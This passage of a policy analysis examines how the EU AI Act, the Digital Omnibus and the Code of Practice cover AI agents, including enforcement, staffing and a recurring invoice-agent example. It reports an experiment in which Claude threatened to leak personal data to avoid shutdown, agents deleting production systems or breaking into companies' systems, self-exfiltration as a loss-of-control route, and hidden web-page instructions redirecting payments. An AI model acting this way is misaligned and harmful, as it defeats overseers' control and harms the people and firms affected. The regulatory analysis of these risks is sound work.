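| Reversing a release | The provider restricts or ends access | The provider can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Filtering requests | The filter runs on the provider's servers | Anyone running the model can remove the filter |
| Monitoring | The provider has logs as well as public sources | The provider mostly relies on public sources and user reports |
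| Adding tools | The provider controls the tools it hosts | Anyone can connect any tool |
| Responding to an incident | The provider can block the account or change the model for everyone | The provider can publish a corrected version and warn users |

Under Measure 5.1, signatories must therefore consider how they will release and distribute the model when they choose safeguards. One of the measure's examples is withholding the weights at first. A provider could offer the model through an API for some months, see what people's agents do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are published, any safeguard that depends on the provider's servers no longer works against people who run their own copies.

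Monitoring may also end too early for open-weight models. Under the Code's definition, post-market monitoring stops when the provider retires the model from the market. Nobody can use an API model after that, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model remain in use, and some of the agents running on them may gain new tools.

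## Who enforces the model duties when agents are involved?

The AI Office enforces the model duties, whoever builds the agent. Most agents, as AI systems, answer to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check in each member state whether products comply with EU law. The main exception is an agent whose maker also developed the model, because the AI Office supervises both. The invoice agent can therefore have one regulator or two, depending on who sells it. (The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.)

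### The AI Office's powers over model providers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions agents among the products that use these models. Four articles of the Act set out the powers:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The provider must hand over its documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to check compliance.
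- **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or to source code, and can appoint outside experts.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

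The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros is 600 million euros. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. So if a provider hides its agent tests, the Commission can fine it without first proving that the tests were inadequate.

According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office will take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

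Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Whether it can depends on the dispute over unreleased models described in the previous section. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, think the current rules do not cover testing. If they are right, the AI Office has no power to evaluate a model that has never been on the market.

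### Article 75 after the Omnibus

The original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company made both the system and its model. The EU's Digital Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to systems and models made by different companies in the same group. It also put AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the AI Office's supervision, regardless of who made the model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

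Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company makes both parts:

- systems related to products under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The authority supervising an agent can change even if the agent doesn't. If the model developer bought the invoice firm, the AI Office would take over from the national authority. A builder that fine-tunes a model past the one-third threshold becomes the provider of the modified model, so the AI Office would arguably supervise its agent too.

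Enforcement is less clear when an agent uses several models. For example, a developer's agent might use the developer's own model for most invoices and send difficult ones to a rival's model. Article 75 covers systems where "the model and the system" come from the same provider, but does not specify what happens when only one of the models does.

### The invoice agent with two regulators

Suppose the agent emails suppliers' staff and lets them believe a human clerk is writing, and one of them complains. Article 50 requires the provider of the agent to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI.

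If an independent firm built the agent on another company's model, the complaint goes to a national authority. Its powers include demanding documents, inspecting premises without notice and taking product samples, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The authority can ask the firm for the agent's instructions, its logs and the software that sends the emails.

The firm may reply that it told the model to disclose that it is an AI, but that the model sometimes stops following the instruction during long tasks. Only the developer is likely to know how often this happens, and the national authority cannot send the developer an Article 91 request. The authority can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate (Article 88(2)), but the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

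Authorities have a stronger route for high-risk systems. Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus did not change, an authority that cannot get the model information it needs can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority investigating an agent that grades students could use this route once the high-risk duties apply, but the invoice agent's regulator cannot, because that agent is not high-risk.

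The AI Office can ask the developer about the dropped instruction and test the model, but Article 91 does not let it demand the firm's logs. Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to help the AI Office exercise its powers, so it could ask one of them to obtain the logs. But Article 75 is about AI systems, so a firm might dispute that paragraph 1b covers an investigation into someone else's model.

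### The invoice agent with one regulator

If the model developer also sells the agent, the AI Office can ask it for any information. As supervisor of the agent, the Office also has powers that the articles on models do not give it. It can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the developer to keep its data. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about 2.7 million euros a day for a developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros.

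A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and it must notify the authority before restricting the agent on that country's market. The four-month limit covers only systems that the AI Office itself supervises, so the independent firm's regulator cannot rely on it.

| Subject | Independent firm's agent | Developer's own agent |
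| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's documentation and tests | AI Office asks the developer | AI Office asks the developer |
| The agent's instructions, permissions and logs | National authority asks the firm | AI Office asks the developer |
| How often the model drops an instruction | National authority has to go through the AI Office | AI Office asks the developer |
| What the customer does with the agent | National authority | National authority, unless the customer belongs to the developer's group |
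| Maximum fine for the undisclosed emails | 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower if the firm is small | 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

An independent firm with a turnover of 4 million euros could be fined at most 120,000 euros for the emails. If the agent merely pays a forged invoice, probably neither regulator has a case against the firm, since the Act has no general rule that an agent must pay the right person.

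### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

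Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other was for summaries of training content and details of how companies comply with EU copyright rules. It went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Article 75a expressly makes answering a simple request voluntary, although a false answer can lead to a fine. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, and Article 101 allows fines for not complying. A model provider would therefore be unwise to treat its request as optional, despite the title.

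The Commission did not contact every leading developer. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October, Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients of the requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the summer's break-ins by agents, including the one at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. The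 August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing those rather than a new round.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a model provider, ordered an evaluation or restricted a model under the Act by early December 2026. The published accounts of the requests don't cover the information that providers owe to agent builders. A firm waiting for documentation from its supplier therefore has no sign yet that the AI Office is enforcing that duty on its own initiative.

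### Does divided competence slow action on agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, and that this could delay intervention. When an agent causes harm, someone has to establish what went wrong before it is clear which regulator should act, and different companies hold the evidence.

In the complaint about the emails, for example, the national authority would have to investigate the firm, learn that the model might be at fault, persuade the Commission to ask the developer, and wait for an answer. The Omnibus removes most of these steps when one company makes both the model and the agent, but leaves them in place for agents that run on another company's model, which is the usual arrangement.

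There is still a case for dividing enforcement. A single office in Brussels could hardly supervise every small firm that sells an agent, and a national authority knows the local language and businesses. The lack of a deadline between the two regulators causes more of the delay than the division itself, and extending the 30-day rule to agents that are not high-risk would remove much of it.

The other criticism is that the AI Office has too few staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 in late 2025, against a target of 140, spread over six units. Only two of these units deal with the rules for agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act. The New Indian Express also reported about 125 staff in October 2026, so the office seems not to have grown, unless the newspaper repeated an old number.

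Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues compare its base salaries for senior technical staff, $52,000 to $109,000, with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They also cite slow hiring procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not specify where the AI Office will get the computing power for its tests.

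They also point out that METR employs 30 people to study almost nothing but the agentic risks of leading models. This is a fair warning about testing but a weaker one about supervision as a whole, because the AI Office does not have to repeat every test. Signatories must run their own tests and bring in outside evaluators, so the Office's staff can read the reports and test only what looks doubtful. They still need to be able to recognise a poor agent test, a skill few people have.

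The workload is also growing. Google said in September that a Gemini model, too, had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### The Commission's answer

In The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already made companies hand over information, though he gave no details. This does not address Benifei's concern that the AI Office has far too few staff for the risk, though Benifei thinks the Act rightly anticipated agents going rogue. The Omnibus added a sentence to Article 64 requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", and it does not set a number of posts.

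Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the Commission's Lead Scientific Adviser. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), drawing on the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. The Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not say which models it will test.

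One lot in a European Commission tender covers evaluating agents, which fits this approach. A contractor could build and maintain test environments with browsers, email accounts and payment services, which a small office would struggle to do. No award of that lot is publicly known, so the tender does not yet show that the AI Office can test agents.

Getting access to models may be as difficult as staffing. Boursorama reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the US government had restricted abroad. ENISA does not have the AI Office's powers under Article 92, so the delay does not prove those powers ineffective. But a developer facing an EU request for access and a conflicting US export order might well obey the order and risk the EU fine. An EU official told AFP that the problem could recur.

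Some of the people AFP interviewed doubt that Brussels wants a conflict with American AI companies, but its record under other digital laws suggests otherwise. The Commission fined Google a total of 890 million euros in July under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. The AI Act cases are at a much earlier stage, and sending a request carries little political risk for the Commission compared with withdrawing a model that thousands of European businesses have built into their agents.

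## Does the Code cover agents well enough?

The Code of Practice requires its signatories to look for risks from agents but gives them little guidance on what to do about those risks. It also barely covers harm from interactions between different companies' agents. The text supports both criticisms well. Several other criticisms concern the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which no revision of the Code could change. Meta, by contrast, complains that the Code already goes further than the Act.

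### Who should carry the duties

*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, argues that rules for agents must bind the model provider, the agent builder and the deployer. Oueslati and Staes-Polet collected possible safeguards from the literature and expert interviews, then matched them to articles of the Act. In his talk on the report, Staes-Polet gave the example of risk identification, where the model provider maps general pathways to harm, the builder works out specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form.

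For the invoice agent, the developer would describe how hidden instructions can redirect a payment. The software firm would analyze that case using its own payment service and 500-euro limit, and the customer would record who approves what. The Act requires none of this, because a wrong payment is usually not a systemic risk and the agent is not high-risk. The Code cannot add the missing duties, because it only details model providers' obligations.

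*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that systems outside the Act's main categories are "largely outside the ambit of the Act", though the bans and transparency duties still apply to them.

Staes-Polet thinks model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the most money and expertise. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company can see. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact with others and state which interactions they have not tested. Builders and deployers would do most of the testing in their own environments.

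Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which sells models, and her rule would reduce the burden on model providers. The rule is still sound for anything that depends on a builder's settings, since a provider cannot test a payment limit it has never seen. It works less well for weaknesses in the model itself. A builder with ten employees cannot test resistance to hidden instructions as thoroughly as the provider can, and hundreds of builders would repeat the same tests.

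### What counts as a foreseeable agent

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office what a model provider must do about "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents, what counts as an adequate safeguard against loss of control, and how providers should handle risks that arise only from interactions between agents.

The Code addresses the first question better than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. Signatories must test a systemic-risk model with scaffolding like that of the agents they expect people to build. In their longer paper, Gardhouse and colleagues call the Code's approach to risk assessment comparatively comprehensive and well suited to finding unexpected failures.

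The Code is vaguer about permissions. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which they say deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Any model provider can foresee that people will give a coding agent access to a terminal, but it is much less clear whether the provider should assume that somebody will let the agent delete live systems without asking for approval. A short list of permissions that providers should assume in their scenarios would resolve most of this uncertainty.

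### Safeguards against loss of control

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that management planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless management cancelled the shutdown.

A signatory that saw this in its tests would have to analyse it as a possible source of loss of control. If it found the risk unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, but the Code does not specify which safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code does not discuss oversight protocols or emergency stops at the level of the model, and mentions making a model's reasoning more transparent only as one example of a safeguard.

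They also doubt that familiar safeguards, such as filters and refusals, work when harm builds up slowly. For example, a criminal might hijack an agent that gives financial advice. Each message may remain helpful while the agent gradually steers the user by choosing what to emphasise and when.

This criticism is mostly right. The one exception is that the Code's security measures require signatories to guard against a model copying itself out of the provider's control, which the Code lists as one route to loss of control.

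The drafters had a reason to leave the rest open, since a fixed list could soon have become outdated. In a recital, signatories recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The Code relies instead on the "state of the art", which forces weaker providers to catch up with better ones. This works for filters, where providers can compare methods, but poorly for controlling agents, where there is no settled practice to catch up with. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the freedom to choose "appropriate" measures makes enforcement harder, since two providers can defend quite different choices.

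A stop button is little use once the invoice agent has sent the money, because the payment cannot be rolled back. Even with a detailed rule, the firm would still need its own approval step.

### Harm that arises between agents

Suppose the invoice agent receives a message about a supplier's new bank account and asks the supplier's agent to confirm it. The supplier's agent assumes from the question that the customer has already checked the account, so it confirms. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the money goes to a fraudster, and each company's log contains only its own half of the exchange.

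Nugteren covers this kind of case in the most detail. The Code requires signatories to consider whether a model tends to collude or to coordinate badly with other AI. But she argues that testing one model's tendencies cannot detect behaviour that exists only when several models interact, and that no provider can test its model against every possible partner.

Her best-known example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs set each other off and temporarily wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value, although none of them had malfunctioned. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a slower case, in which pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins. Neither case involved language models, so the problem doesn't depend on a particular technology.

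Nugteren's evidence from language models is weaker. She reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone, and concludes that the failure came only from their interaction. But the study she cites, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, is about people who combine models on purpose to misuse them, and the Code already requires signatories to test against misusers. The result is weak evidence about agents that interact by accident.

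She is more convincing on what happens after an incident. In research she cites, the best AI system identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30% of the cases. The researchers had complete logs, whereas a model provider investigating an incident between its own model and a rival's would have only part of them.

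Reporting is also split between the model provider, which reports to the AI Office, and the provider of a high-risk system, which reports to a national authority. Each describes only what is in its own logs. If the two agents belong to different companies, there may be four reports, none of which fully describes what happened.

Gardhouse and Oueslati say that the Code does not settle whether model providers bear any responsibility for such harm. However, Article 55 of the Act covers systemic risks that may stem from the use of a model, and use includes letting it interact with other agents. A provider therefore cannot exclude these risks altogether, but nothing specifies how much it must do about a risk that it shares with a competitor.

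Nugteren overstates the Code when she writes that it requires techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, which are only one of its optional examples. The European Commission cites the same example in its FAQ entry on how the Code deals with agents, without mentioning that it is optional.

### Who has to prevent misuse

Gardhouse and Oueslati write of the misuse of agents that "only model providers must address such risks" and that agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. This is too strong, because Article 9(2)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the longer paper by Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledges.

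They also object that the attacks listed in Article 15, such as data poisoning, do not fit agents that follow instructions hidden in a web page. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", which can easily cover such instructions. The article also has a general requirement that systems resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour.

The claim is nearly right for agents that are not high-risk. The invoice firm has no duty under the Act to consider how a criminal might use its agent. Only providers of systemic-risk models must deal with misuse, so an agent built on an ordinary model could reach the market without anyone having a duty to address it.

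### Rules written for fixed products

The broadest criticism concerns the Act's design. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it regulates models and systems as separate objects, and assumes that someone can identify each one's risks in advance and trace them to a particular company. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can change every week. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) reports a similar view from a European committee of computing experts, which calls the Act a strong foundation but wants continuous oversight.

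The criticism applies more to the high-risk rules than to the Code, because the Code's signatories must keep reassessing their models after release. The Code's weakness is that its duties apply to the model, while the changes happen in thousands of agents that the provider cannot see.

Nannini and colleagues find that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. On their reading, the Act would keep such agents off the market once the high-risk duties apply. This doesn't contradict the view above, because the two concern different agents. A hiring agent that learns from each recruiter may be impossible to sell lawfully, while an invoice agent that learns in the same way faces almost no rules.

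The four specified risks also leave out some likely harms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that they mainly reflect traditional AI safety concerns and barely mention fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. It describes this as a compromise after considerable tension in the negotiations.

An AI personal assistant with access to someone's medical and bank records might pass financial details to a doctor's office when it books an appointment. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a signatory must address such a privacy harm only if it meets the definition of systemic risk, which a leak by one assistant would not. Data protection law still applies, and the Code was never meant to replace it.

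### The case for neutral rules

The Commission says the Act's definitions of a model and a system are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the existing rules apply. Nannini and colleagues criticise the lack of guidance but agree that the Act deliberately leaves agents undefined. The legislature defined AI systems by what they do so that it would not have to rewrite the law whenever the technology changed.

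Experience supports that choice. A legal definition from April 2025, when Staes-Polet still counted chain-of-thought reasoning as scaffolding, would already have needed repair.

Neutral wording has also proved flexible. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat components that together influence a high-risk decision as one system. According to Nugteren, this expressly includes agents whose linked actions serve such a purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a hiring agent into one program that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that writes the rejections. Nugteren welcomes this but notes that it does not cover agents under separate control.

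Laws other than the AI Act also apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues map the Act together with eight other EU instruments. For an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments, they list data protection law, and the Act's high-risk rules if the agent also assesses creditworthiness. Anyone who looks only at the Code will underestimate the protection people have.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter limited it to models. They had little choice because Article 55 does not bind system providers, and they mention "challenging legal constraints" in their statement on the Future of Life Institute site. Covering systems too would have subjected thousands of agent builders, many as small as the invoice firm, to outside evaluation and reporting requirements designed for OpenAI and Google.

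These are good reasons for not writing a separate law for agents, but they do not answer the critics' main point. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents and dispute only how well it fits them. Neutral definitions settle which rules apply, but a provider also needs to know what it must do to comply when its model runs unsupervised for a day. The Commission partly concedes this by calling its views preliminary.

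### Does the Code go too far?

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Meta as the prominent holdout and say it still publicly opposes the Code.

Meta has a point about some details. Article 55 does not mention independent outside evaluators or a five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack, but the Code's signatories commit to both. The objection is weaker for agent testing, because Article 55 itself requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. It is hard to see how a test without tools could meet that standard for a model that people mainly use with tools.

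The Code is voluntary, but it also influences non-signatories because the Commission suggests that they carry out a gap analysis against it, so Meta's complaint matters in practice.

The parliamentary negotiator Brando Benifei takes the opposite view. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes him as saying that model providers "obtained important concessions". Gardhouse and colleagues also report concerns that several American providers had privileged access late in the drafting, but they cite an article that Oueslati co-wrote, so this is not independent support.

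Providers' complaint that the Code is burdensome and critics' complaint that it is thin can both be true. The Code imposes demanding procedures, with reports, deadlines and evaluators, but sets few requirements for which safeguards an agent's model must have.

The drafting chairs want the Commission to ease the burden by stating that the systemic-risk duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This would help providers of older models, and it would also confirm that the Code does not cover most everyday failures of agents.

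### Who could change the rules, and how soon

The proposals differ mainly in who has to agree to them. The timings below are estimates, except for the official target for standards.

| Remedy | Who adopts it | How soon | What it could do for agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | AI Office or Commission | Months | Explain foreseeable integration and loss-of-control safeguards |
| Revised Code | Drafters, with providers willing to sign | 2027 or later | Add specific safeguards for models used in agents |
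| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Target of late 2026 | Explain oversight and robustness for high-risk agents |
| Amended annexes | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Perhaps a year | Add tool use to what builders receive |
| New legislation | Parliament and Council | Eight months to several years | Create duties for agents that are not high-risk |

**Guidance** is the quickest remedy and the one Gardhouse and Oueslati prefer for models. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Safety and Security chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the Office could specify what counts as a foreseeable agent without reopening the Code. The Commission's plans for its guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that this guidance would take about seven months to go from draft to final version.

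The AI Office already explains the Code to signatories in their task force. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July meeting covered the use of data on how people use models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider may go further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office insisted that such clauses are for exceptional circumstances and need safeguards. The account of the meeting does not mention agents, although they are relevant to both subjects.

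Nugteren recommends that the Commission require interaction tests wherever a model will foreseeably work with other agents. However, guidance can only interpret existing duties. The Commission could say that Article 55 already requires these tests for systemic-risk models, but there is no such duty to interpret for ordinary models.

**A revised Code** could go into more detail, but no review date or draft is public. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. The original Code took nine months to draft. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* also calls for regular updates, with more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations.

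A stricter Code could lose signatories, since they can leave at any time. The Commission would then have to decide whether a detailed text with fewer signatories protects people better than a vaguer one that most large developers accept. The Code would probably lose little support by adding a few precise requirements for agents, such as a duty to document tests with other models.

**Harmonised standards** will matter for agents in areas such as hiring, but not for the invoice agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards bodies to explain how human oversight works for autonomous agents, how to manage data that an agent collects while it works, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. For instance, an agent that allocates housing assistance has to weigh speed against fairness.

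The draft standards address some of the risks agents pose. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account, and the cybersecurity draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk. But most of the drafts had not reached public consultation by early 2026, and recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most members of the responsible committee come from industry, and that the accuracy standard describes metrics without setting a minimum score.

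Amending the annexes would be the most direct way to help agent builders. A delegated act that added tool use to Annex XII would bind every provider that must give builders information, including those that have not signed the Code.

Extending the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is harder. The Future Society suggests updating it for agents. Nugteren reports a proposal by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo for a "Risk Jump", under which a highly autonomous system would become high-risk whatever its field. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent can act on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. But Article 7, in its 2024 wording, lets the Commission add uses only within the areas that Annex III already covers. A general autonomy threshold would therefore need an act of Parliament and the Council.

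**New legislation** can pass quickly when governments want it to. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, but it mostly postponed and simplified duties, while the AI Act took more than three years. Gardhouse and colleagues point to laws in California and New York that attach duties to large developers instead of to particular models or systems, which avoids arguments about classification. They concede that this approach misses small companies with highly capable agents.

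Legislation is also the only remedy that could bind companies that merely supply tools for agents that are not high-risk. Under the current Act, the company that supplies the invoice agent's browser is neither a model provider nor the provider of the agent. It does not have to tell the invoice firm about a security flaw unless another law or their contract requires it.
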